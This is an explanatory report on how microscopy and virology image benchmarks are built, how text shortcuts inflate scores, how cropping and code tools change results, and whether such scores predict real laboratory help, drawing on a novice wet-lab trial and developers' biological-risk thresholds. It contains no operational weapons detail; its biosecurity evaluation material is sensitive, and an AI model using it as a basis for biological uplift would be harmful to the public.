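A model can often answer an image question without the image by using a text shortcut, which is a cue in the wording or the answer options. *MicroVQA*, which presents 1,042 microscopy questions, describes how easily these cues arise even when experts write the questions carefully.

Twelve biologists each wrote about 90 questions, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. They took the images from their own experiments, public databases and recent papers. Each question came with a detailed free-text answer and an explanation of the experiment. Most of the questions clearly required analysing the image.

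To test models, the researchers first made a multiple-choice version in the usual way, by giving a language model each question and answer and asking it to write the options. GPT-4o answered 93% of these questions correctly without the images.

The researchers read GPT-4o's reasoning and found that it could rule out many of the wrong options using general biology. Other wrong options were vague, while the correct one was specific. They suggest that language models have difficulty writing convincing wrong answers when the correct answer is long and the subject is specialised. Troubleshooting questions often have both features, since a good answer includes the fault, an explanation and a remedy.

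Despite the 93%, the biologists may have written questions that need images. One question asks where a protein is in a group of cells and how much of it they contain. Without the image, someone answering in free text could only guess at the protein and its location. If the question comes with a list of options, that person knows one of them is right and can use the list as evidence.

### What MicroVQA's rewriting changed

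The researchers then rewrote the questions in two stages. First, a team led by a doctor trained in writing medical exam questions converted 50 by hand, following the rules of a medical examination board. The team then used those 50 to tune the instructions for a language model, which converted the rest.

Many of the results still had text shortcuts, so the researchers built a program called RefineBot, which works in a loop:

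1. One language model answers the question and summarises the strategy it used, such as ruling out an option because the process it mentions does not happen inside a virus.
2. A second model rewrites the question and the wrong options so that this strategy no longer works.
3. A third model checks that the new question and answer still mean the same as the original.
4. If the first model still answers correctly, the loop starts again.

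The loop ends when the first model gets the question wrong, the check fails or the program reaches a set number of rounds. GPT-4o was used for all three roles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also used as the model that answers. The biologists then reviewed every question and corrected about 12% of them.

Scores fell sharply between the two stages, even though the models had the images both times.

| Model | After the first stage | After RefineBot |
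|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 51.7% |
| o1 | 81.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 51.1% |

The models lost roughly 30 points because the questions became harder, which can happen without the image becoming more important. RefineBot stops when a model answers incorrectly, whether because the image is now essential, because the options have become very subtle or because two of them are defensible. The biologists' review should have removed many questions of the last kind. Human experts averaged only 50.3% on the finished set, which the researchers attribute to the range of specialist fields it covers.

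Measuring what the images contribute after the rewriting requires comparing scores on the finished questions with and without them. GPT-4o scored 46.8% with the images. If it scored 22% without them, which is the guessing rate, the images would add about 25 points, but if it scored 40%, they would add only about 7.

One published question, about the location and amount of a protein, suggests that some shortcuts can remain. In several wrong options in both of its multiple-choice versions, every cell contains about the same amount of the protein. Many biologists would doubt this before looking at the image, because cells grown together often differ. Discarding those options leaves two choices in each version, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

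An analysis of errors also suggests that the finished questions depend considerably on the images. Three biomedical experts studied 30 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spending at least 45 minutes on each. They classed half as errors in expert-level perception, 30% as gaps in knowledge and 13% as overgeneralisation. In one case the model mistook small dark particles in an electron micrograph for ribosomes when they were stress granules. The researchers suspect the model was influenced by how often ribosomes appear in writing about electron microscopy. With only 30 cases, the true share of perception errors could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

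The rewriting also made comparisons between models slightly unfair. GPT-4o lost 41% of its earlier score while o1 lost 35%, probably because RefineBot had tuned the questions against GPT-4o's strategies.

### How well does SPUR's filter work?

Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o try each of SPUR's 7,608 candidate questions ten times without the image. They deleted, rather than rewrote, any question the model answered correctly at least five times. This removed 21.2% of the candidates, or about 1,600 questions.

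Luck explains only a few of these removed questions. A model guessing on a five-option question would get it right in at least five of ten attempts about 3% of the time, so chance alone would have removed roughly 250 questions. Well over a thousand must therefore have contained a clue to the answer, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o not to draw the questions from captions or the surrounding text.

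The filter is not strict enough to guarantee that the remaining questions require genuine visual reasoning, though Ding and colleagues say they do. If GPT-4o has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly without the image, twice the guessing rate, that question has a 63% chance of passing the filter. At 30%, the chance of passing is 85%. The question about GAPDH as a comparison protein is one that passed.

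The filter is also limited by GPT-4o's knowledge. A newer model with more knowledge of biology may find clues in the text that GPT-4o missed, so questions that passed the filter can become easier to answer without images as models improve. Ding and colleagues could detect this by running the current best model on the finished questions without the images. This would also show how much of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's high score on conclusions about direction comes from the text.

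### Clues that also exist in the laboratory

Some clues in the text of a troubleshooting question are fair, because a scientist would have the same information in the laboratory. A model that identifies the week-old culture as a possible cause is using evidence that an experienced colleague would also use. A list of options gives help that the laboratory would not, since knowing the four likely explanations for a blank gel would solve much of a student's problem for her.

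When the questions are multiple choice, a score from an image removal test reflects clues in both the written description and the list of answers. Suppose a model scores 30% without images when it chooses from a list, but only 12% when it has to write its own answer. The list accounts for the other 18 points, some from guessing and some from recognising an explanation the model could not have thought of. The 12% is a better estimate of how often the written description is enough by itself.

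The VCT allows both answer formats, so researchers could run all four combinations on it. Its multiple-response format makes elimination harder, but a model can still judge each statement from general knowledge. A statement such as "leaving the gel in the stain for longer would make faint bands easier to see" is often true whatever the photograph shows.

### Text-only models on virology questions

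The text-only gpt-oss models beat the 40% human baseline on OpenAI's Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology test. This may be weaker evidence that models can do without images than it first seems, because the main text of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does not explain what those models received in place of any images.

According to an appendix to the card, OpenAI asked outside experts, including SecureBio and the AI evaluation organisation METR, to review its methods. In response to the recommendations it received, OpenAI ran "text-only versions" of the virology test and updated its results to make them easier to compare. OpenAI does not say whether it left out the image questions or kept them without the images, which models took the text-only versions, or whether the published chart shows those scores.

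If OpenAI left out the image questions, the result measures only how well gpt-oss answers text questions. If it kept them without their images, the result is half of an image removal test, which a vision-language model's scores with and without the images would complete. The card lists 350 questions, which fits the second possibility slightly better, although OpenAI may have been describing the full set.

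Even under the second possibility, a score above 40% would be weak evidence that the model used the images. Suppose 69% of the 350 questions have images, as in the original VCT. A model that answered every text question correctly would then need only about 13% of the image questions to reach 40%, and blind guessing would get 25% on ordinary questions with four options. A more realistic model would miss many text questions, so it would have to answer more of the image questions from their wording alone, but the card does not report separate scores for text and image questions.

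OpenAI also ran the final 322-question VCT, according to the same appendix, again without explaining how it handled the images for gpt-oss.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says explicitly that Meta excluded multimodal tasks. It compares the four models with a human score of 22.0% but does not say whether that score covers only the text questions or the whole test. The conclusion that Code World Model performs about as well as human experts is therefore approximate, though a difference of a percentage point or two would hardly change it.

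Reflection AI used the 107 text questions in the July 2026 edition and left out the 172 that require images. Its Beam model scored 52.0%, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%, while Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5%. Each model answered every question three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers. But with only 107 questions, each score still has a margin of roughly 9 points either way, so the order could easily change on another set of questions.

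Experts scored 21.1% on the same text questions, so the models' lead over individual virologists does not depend on images. Reflection AI warns against treating its figures as scores on the complete test. Beam's 52% corresponds to about 56 correct answers. If it got every image question wrong, it would score 20% on all 279 questions, slightly below the experts. If it could answer 30% of the image questions from their wording, it would score 38%. Whether Beam roughly matched the experts or clearly beat them would therefore depend on how many image questions it could answer from the text alone.

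The newer edition has 279 questions, down from 322 in the original, and Reflection AI does not explain why. Image questions fell from 221 to 172, while text questions rose from 101 to 107. SecureBio may have removed image questions with errors or shortcuts, or turned some into text questions. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the images matter more in the new edition than in the old one.

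SecureBio's account of the original test does not give separate scores for the image and text questions. We can't work them out by combining reports, because none of the models with a score in that account appears in Meta's or Reflection AI's text-only results. But both companies tested models that accept images, including Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3. If they ran those models on the image questions with and without the images, that would be an image removal test for virology troubleshooting.

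## Do cropping, measuring and longer reasoning repair misread images?

Cropping and measuring correct many misreadings of images, but longer reasoning alone seldom does. Claude Opus 5 answered 24.4% of the VIALS questions correctly in one pass and 65.8% when it could write code to examine the images. A model's score without tools can therefore be far below what it achieves with ordinary software. On SPUR, models usually did worse when they only added reasoning steps than when they answered directly.

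### How a model measures a band

In direct reading, a model receives the image once and answers. In tool-assisted reading, it can also write short programs, run them on the image file, look at the results and write more. Suppose a student asks whether lane 3 of her Western blot contains more of a protein than lane 1. A model with tools might proceed as follows:

1. It crops the row of bands, enlarges the crop and views it as a new image.
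2. It places a box of the same size around each of the two bands.
3. It calculates the average darkness inside each box, on a scale from 0 (white) to 255 (black), and gets 110 for lane 1 and 124 for lane 3.
4. It measures the empty membrane beside each band, which gives 30 for lane 1 and 40 for lane 3. After subtraction, the bands measure 80 and 84, so lane 3 is 5% stronger.
5. It draws the boxes on the blot and looks again. If a box cuts off part of a band or includes a scratch, the model moves it and repeats the measurement.

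Without background subtraction, lane 3 would look 13% stronger. If the model subtracted lane 1's background from both bands, the difference would be 18%. If both bands were completely black in the image, the program would measure no difference, even if lane 3 held twice as much protein.

An accurate measurement can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a protein's band measures 5% stronger in lane 3, but the comparison protein is 10% stronger there because more sample went into that lane. The corrected ratio is 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95, so lane 3 has about 5% less of the protein relative to the amount loaded.

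Cropping helps partly because models accept images only up to a certain size. The technology site allthings.how gives a limit of 2,576 pixels for Claude Opus 4.7. Software would have to shrink a gel scan 5,152 pixels wide to half its size, so two bands six pixels apart would end up three pixels apart. Cropping the scan to one lane keeps the bands six pixels apart.

### The VIALS runs with tools

Lau and colleagues gave seven models a Linux computer with image-analysis software and no internet access. The models could measure the images with code and view crops of them. The marking was the same as in the direct runs, and each model again made three attempts at each task.

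Each model also needs software, called a harness, that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The researchers used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, which works with models from several companies. The token column shows how many times more text and image data the model processed than in direct reading.

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Tokens | Cost per attempt with tools |
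|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139× | $0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | 182× | $1.05 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28× | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432× | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40× | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11× | $0.16 |
| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37× | $0.34 |
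| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285× | $0.72 |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10× | $0.01 |

Without tools, all the models except GLM-4.6V scored within six points of one another. With tools, their scores ranged from 35.2% to 65.8%, and Kimi K3 moved from near the bottom of that group to near the top. The top three models' scores are too close to rank on 161 tasks.

GLM-4.6V's small drop could be due to chance, but tools didn't help it. To benefit from them, a model has to write working code and choose the right thing to measure, and GLM-4.6V may not be good enough at either.

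The choice of harness made little difference for Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49% with Codex and 40% with OpenCode, a difference of about 14 tasks. It also used 3.5 times as many tokens with Codex. Reports of a model's score "with tools" should therefore name the harness.

The token figures probably exaggerate how much extra reasoning the models did, because a model usually rereads the earlier steps at each new step. Companies often charge less for repeated text, which may explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash used 432 times as many tokens but cost only 56 times as much.

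Lau and colleagues consider the cost a serious drawback because drug screening can produce images for hundreds of thousands of treatments. Reading 100,000 images with Claude Opus 5 would cost about $92,000 with tools and $6,500 without. But 92 cents for one image would hardly matter to a student with a failed gel or to someone misusing biology, so evaluators have little reason to discount these scores because of cost.

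### A perception gap and an interpretation gap

Lau and colleagues divide the models' failures into two gaps. The perception gap consists of errors that disappear when a model can crop, enlarge and measure. They take this as a sign that the model had much of the necessary knowledge but couldn't apply it when viewing the image without tools. The interpretation gap consists of failures that remain with tools, which even the best model has on about a third of tasks. They attribute these failures mainly to misread scientific conventions and poor use of domain knowledge.

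Tools also give a model more chances to correct itself, but this can't explain the largest gains. Without tools, the best model got only about 40% of the tasks right in at least one of three attempts. Three models scored above 60% with tools, even though they had to commit to one answer per attempt.

The effect of extra computation is harder to rule out, because no run gave a model a similar amount of computation without tools. Computation alone does not seem to be enough. In direct reading, Kimi K3 used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly a million tokens per attempt and gained only 14 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the harness that used more tokens, so computation may account for part of the gain.

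Tools also help with arithmetic, which is separate from perception. Lau and colleagues' error percentages imply that Claude Opus 5 failed 136 tasks at least once in direct reading, and that 14 of these failures were calculation errors. Correcting all 14 would raise the model's score by at most 9 points, but its score rose by 41 with tools.

A larger problem is that some tasks favour measuring over looking. In the eight-lane blot task, the correct ranking depends on a 5% difference that few scientists could see reliably. A model that finds this difference with code shows that it can measure, but its earlier answer of a tie was not necessarily a misreading by human standards.

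Software generated some of the benchmark's plasmid maps, evolutionary trees and blots, and these clean images are easier to measure than real gels. On a plasmid map, for example, a program can find the ends of a coloured bar to the nearest pixel. Lau and colleagues don't break down the scores with tools by kind of image, so the gain on real gels could be much smaller than 41 points.

The evidence for the interpretation gap is weaker, because the published error classes cover only the direct runs. The classifier attributed 25 of Claude Opus 5's 136 failures in those runs to a misread convention or a wrong scientific principle. With tools, the model still failed the equivalent of 55 tasks. Even if all 25 were among them, about 30 would be tasks that the classifier had put in another class, usually for counting errors, choosing the wrong value or overlooking evidence.

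Some of those 30 may contain a second mistake that appeared only after the model corrected the first. The classifier also was not given the images. Still, the remaining failures probably include many perception errors that the tools did not repair, such as both the model and its code counting two touching cells as one.

### Cropping published figures

Cropping also helps with published figures, though less than the full set of tools did on VIALS. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares scores on three tests with and without a simple cropping tool.

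| Test | Opus 4.5 without | Opus 4.5 with | Opus 4.6 without | Opus 4.6 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA (figures from biology papers) | 56.6% | 69.4% | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts from research papers) | 65.7% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | 70.6% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 77.3% |

Cropping added 20 points to Opus 4.6's score on FigQA but only 3 on MMMU-Pro. A likely reason is that FigQA questions often depend on one small part of a crowded figure.

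Opus 4.6 scored barely higher than Opus 4.5 on FigQA without the cropping tool, but nine points higher with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of the crops, which a test without tools would not have shown.

The 20-point gain may be slightly too high, because it was measured with the grader that Anthropic later replaced. In the April rerun (*Section 6*), the gain was about 17 points. The April tools also included Python software for processing images, but the score with tools was no higher than in February, so cropping may provide most of the benefit for published figures.

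In the same April tests, Claude Mythos Preview gained nine points with tools. This was a smaller gain than Opus 4.6's because Mythos Preview had fewer errors to correct. Tools removed 46% of Mythos Preview's errors and 40% of Opus 4.6's.

For the later Claude Opus 4.7, allthings.how gives a FigQA score of 78.6%, compared with 74.0% for Opus 4.6. The 74.0% is close to Opus 4.6's score with tools and far above its score without them, so both models probably had tools. Anthropic's more recent cards, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, list Chartography and three other image tests in place of FigQA.

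### More reasoning without another look

Ding and colleagues tested whether models read SPUR's multi-panel figures better when they reason in more steps. They compared direct answers with four methods, none of which requires further training:

- DDCoT breaks the question into smaller ones.
- VoT asks the model to describe what it pictures as it reasons.
- VIC plans the reasoning before using the image.
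- Cantor makes a plan that includes what to observe.

| Model | Direct | DDCoT | VoT | VIC | Cantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 59.9% | 48.9% | 58.5% | 32.0% | 55.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 51.9% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 42.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.8% | 46.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4% | 45.2% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 45.0% |

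Only five of the 20 combinations of model and method beat direct answering, and the largest gain was 2.4 points. The two best models did worse with every method. VIC, which plans without the image, lowered every model's score by 10 to 28 points.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues split 423 reasoning questions by whether Qwen3-VL had perceived the image correctly.

| Method | Accuracy when perception was correct | Accuracy when perception was wrong |
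|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.7% | 32.4% |
| DDCoT | 82.7% | 23.7% |
| VoT | 98.6% | 9.3% |
| VIC | 65.7% | 30.3% |
| Cantor | 79.7% | 40.2% |

With VoT, the model drew the right conclusion from almost every image it had perceived correctly, but it did worse than random guessing among five options when it had misperceived the image. In the earlier example of the dark bacteria, a model that misreads the 707 base-pair band as 616 and then reasons carefully will conclude that the gene is damaged. A model that answers quickly may correctly suggest a missing chemical simply because that is a common cause.

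If the questions in each group are the same for every method, VoT beats direct answering only when the model perceives more than 46% of the images correctly. But the groups may differ, because VoT makes the model write down what it pictures, so a reviewer could find a misperception that would stay hidden in a short answer. The gap between 98.6% and 9.3% may partly reflect how easily reviewers can spot errors in the text.

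Cantor was the only method that helped in both groups. Ding and colleagues credit its observation plan, which raised Qwen3-VL's average on the perception questions from 49.5% to 52.0%. But the model's overall score barely changed, because with Cantor the model did worse on questions that compared panels.

Training a model to reason may work better than prompting it to. A version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason before answering scored 56.1% on SPUR, four points more than the version in the table. That gain is small compared with those from tools on VIALS, though the two tests used different models and questions.

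### An agent that zooms and can abstain

*A Multimodal Literature Agent as Substrate for Autonomous Biology Research*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that searches for papers and stores their figures and tables for retrieval. A vision-language model then examines the chosen figure in several rounds, zooming in as needed. If the search has found the wrong figure, the model can flag the mistake and decline to answer from it.

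The agent scored 62.5% on FigQA2, 88.8% on TableQA2 and 88.6% on LitQA3, all parts of LABBench2. Its developers report leads of 4.4, 9.5 and 4.1 points over the best public results they compared it with.

The agent's lead on figures is weak evidence that zooming helps. It amounts to about four of FigQA2's 101 questions, which could be chance. The lead was almost as large on LitQA3, where the answers are in the text and zooming should matter little, so better searching could explain both. The 9.5-point lead on tables is harder to attribute to chance, but it could also come from finding the right table more often.

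The option to abstain would be useful at the bench too. If a student uploads a photograph of the wrong gel, the best response is to ask for the right one. However, a model can more easily notice that a figure doesn't match the question than that it has miscounted a band. In the VIALS confidence test, models often gave high ratings to wrong answers, so abstaining would probably prevent few of those errors.

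### What scores without tools understate

A test without tools can understate how much an image contributes to troubleshooting. In the earlier example of an image removal test, the images raised the model's score from 66 to 91 of the 221 image questions, or by 11 percentage points. If the model could also crop and measure the images, and this raised its score to 113, the images would add 21 points.

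For a fair comparison, researchers should provide the same software and computing budget when they remove the images. Otherwise, part of the gain could come from more reasoning or from arithmetic done in code.

The VIALS scores with tools may still overstate how well models troubleshoot, because the questions specify what to look for. The blot question names the protein and asks for a ranking of the lanes. A student whose purified protein has stopped working may just upload her gel and ask why. Code can accurately measure a faint band below the main one, but the model must first identify protein breakdown as a possible cause and check for that band.

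## Do image-question scores predict help in a real laboratory?

So far, high scores on image questions have been a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. The best evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 153 novices. Novices who could use models that had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and its models are now more than a year old.

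### What a test question leaves out

Take the earlier example of the phage plate with no plaques. A test question about it would give the model several things that a student would have to provide herself:

- A usable image. The question writer chooses a sharp photograph in even light, while the student may photograph the dish through a wet lid.
- The right controls. A control is a sample that differs from the experiment in one known way. If a phage stock that worked last week also gives no plaques, the fault probably lies in the bacteria or the agar. The student can't show the model a control plate that she never made.
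- The image that matters. In the earlier example of the dark bacteria, the gel holds the useful evidence, but a beginner might send a picture of the dark colonies.
- A well-framed question. The test question mentions the week-old bacterial culture. The student may leave this out because she doesn't know that it matters.

A real exchange also allows things that a test question does not:

- Follow-up questions. The model can ask how old the culture was.
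- New images. It can ask for another photograph with the lid off.
- A second attempt. The student can repeat the experiment with a fresh culture and find out whether the advice was right.

These differences have opposite effects. Suppose a model needs all four inputs and solves 45% of such problems when it has them, and the student gets each input right 80% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, the model's first answer will be right about 18% of the time (0.45 × 0.8⁴). Over three independent attempts, she has about a 46% chance of getting at least one right answer, almost the same as the test score. But three attempts take days, and they aren't independent if she repeats the same mistake, such as photographing every plate through a wet lid.

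A model can also be given a good image and still recommend the wrong next step. In one chemistry question from Li and colleagues, the expert answer was to stir a mixture of solid and liquid, take a sample containing both, and dissolve it before analysis. A model proposed removing the solid and analysing only the clear liquid, which would miss any product in the solid. A question writer can also include the earlier steps of an experiment, which a novice may not have written down.

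*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about and modify laboratory protocols, describes a related weakness. Models drew conclusions from experimental evidence fairly well but did worse when a task needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely or best approach. This finding is only a rough guide because it comes from an informal look at the failures. The weakness matters at the bench because several causes can often explain the same blank plate, and the student has to decide which to check first.

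### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

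Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models, which included sending images.

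The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that stand in for a virology workflow: growing cells, assembling plasmids and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling plasmids | 16% | 18% |
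| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an RNA sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

(The rates for pipetting, plasmids, virus production and RNA are calculated from the published differences and ratios between the groups.)

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 62.5%). The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one result of this size could be due to chance.

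Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and some harm. If 20% of people succeed without a model, about 28% would succeed with one, though the figure could be from 15% to 52%.

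There are other signs of a modest benefit. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons mostly involve the same people and are weaker evidence than independent comparisons would be.

The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. But the actual rates were low, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

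### Did participants send images?

About 60% of the model group uploaded at least one image. The count leaves out images sent to Claude, which processed about a quarter of the text handled by all the models, so the true share may be higher.

Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images were not more likely to succeed at growing cells. Uploading one standard deviation more images was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success, with a 95% range from 0.59 to 1.52. Growing cells is a good task for this check because it requires judging by eye whether the cells are healthy and how much of the dish they cover.

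This result does not show that images were useless, because participants chose when to send them. Suppose participants whose cells are thriving succeed 80% of the time and rarely send a photograph, while those whose cells are struggling succeed 40% of the time without a photograph and 60% with one. The photographs help, but the people who send them still succeed less often than those with thriving cells. The number of images also does not show whether the model read them correctly.

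Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach skills such as keeping a culture sterile or recognising healthy cells better than a text conversation does. Image questions test whether a model can judge a picture the learner supplies, but a learner who has seen healthy cells in a video can make the comparison herself. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any model, so beginners can evidently learn much of this visual skill in other ways.

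To measure what images add, a trial would need a third group whose models accept only text. If success at growing cells were 69% with images and 55% without, the same gap as between the two groups in the table, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If images raised success by only half as much, from 62% to 69%, they would need nearly 800 in each group.

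Other evidence on people sharing images with models is less direct. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the models, and in one exchange they showed a model two figures from an unpublished study. They knew which figures mattered and could recognise a wrong answer, so their conversations are weak evidence of how well a model would help a novice with a failed gel.

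### What the trial says about current models

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models in ordinary chat interfaces. If access to models had raised completion to 40%, as the planners assumed, about 31 people in the group with access would have finished the core sequence instead of four.

The study is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The best reported VCT score is now about one and a half times o3's, and newer models can crop and measure images with code. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

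Whether a better model would have changed the outcome depends on why people failed. In the plasmid task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but more accurate image reading would not fix them, because they are about sequences and reagents.

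Some of the obstacles may come from the user. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

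A written task produced very different results. In 2025, Anthropic reported trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to participants who used Claude Opus 4 than to those with only the internet, and the Claude users' plans had far fewer critical failures. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants who could use the same model showed no clear advantage in the laboratory. People can write a high-scoring plan without having to keep cells alive, so a model's help with writing one is weak evidence that it would help in the laboratory.

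Anthropic said at the time that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the trial by Hong and colleagues, so that is probably the study Anthropic meant. The funders had input into parts of the trial's design but no authority over it.

### Epoch AI's critique and SecureBio's reply

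Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, criticised question tests in June 2025, before the trial began. They reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers. Automatically marked question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

They consider the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench because it targets practical know-how relevant to viruses. Some LAB-Bench questions are about faulty protocols, for example, and a real user could look up the correct version. They are still sceptical about inferring practical help from any such test, because question tests almost always leave out the complications of real work.

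Ho and Berg say the tests largely leave out physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since virology experts do not seem to rank it above other obstacles. They also argue that some tacit knowledge is not physical, so a high score should still change a sceptic's mind somewhat.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations of the time made AI-assisted misuse seem plausible but did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could succeed. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

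They called for physical trials but expected these to have biases of their own. A trial may overstate a model's help if the tasks are too simple or the organisers supply the equipment, and understate it if the trial is too short or the participants lack motivation. In the later trial, Hong and colleagues provided a full laboratory and simplified the plasmid task, which could overstate the help, but limited the work to eight weeks, which could understate it.

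SecureBio has answered a different objection, that anyone who can ask a detailed troubleshooting question must already be fairly expert. It accepts that this is partly true, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where she gets stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists expect she couldn't solve without experienced guidance.

The trial supports this reply only in part. The model group got further through most of the steps, which fits SecureBio's argument. But many people got stuck on more basic problems than the VCT covers. Only 29% of the model group and 24% of the internet group produced even one acceptable plasmid. Many of the others struggled to choose the right materials, which a beginner has to do before there is a gel to photograph. An image-question score can't predict how well a model helps at that stage.

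SecureBio's reply may apply better to people with some training. A graduate student already knows how to grow cells and choose reagents, so the problem that stops her is more likely to resemble a VCT question. SecureBio asked some of the virologists in its 2025 study about this, and almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems, though none was using one at work at the time.

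### How developers turn scores into decisions

Developers' safety policies define their thresholds by what a person could do with a model's help, not by test scores. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI's "High" level means meaningful help for people with few resources and moderate scientific training, and its "Critical" level means meaningful help for well-resourced experts. Developers therefore have to judge what a score of 57% on the VCT implies about how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

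Image questions are a small part of the evidence for that judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists nine sets of biological risk results, one of which is multimodal virology. The others include long written virology tasks, computational biology, trials with human participants, and red teaming, in which experts test how much dangerous help they can get from the model.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, some without safeguards, and counted all their scores. Its specialist teams then wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

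*Section 2* lists Claude Mythos Preview's VCT result alongside a virology uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without one. The VCT score rose by about nine percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In the trial, people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by those who used Opus 4.6. The trial addresses the threshold question more directly because it includes the user.

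Trial results can also be hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement over people without the model, who scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic did not state in the system card whether scores above 100% were possible. None of the evaluations they reviewed from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had its own clear risk threshold.

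GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences. In its 2026 card for the model, OpenAI concluded that the results of its biological and chemical evaluations, taken together, met the High threshold but not the Critical one.

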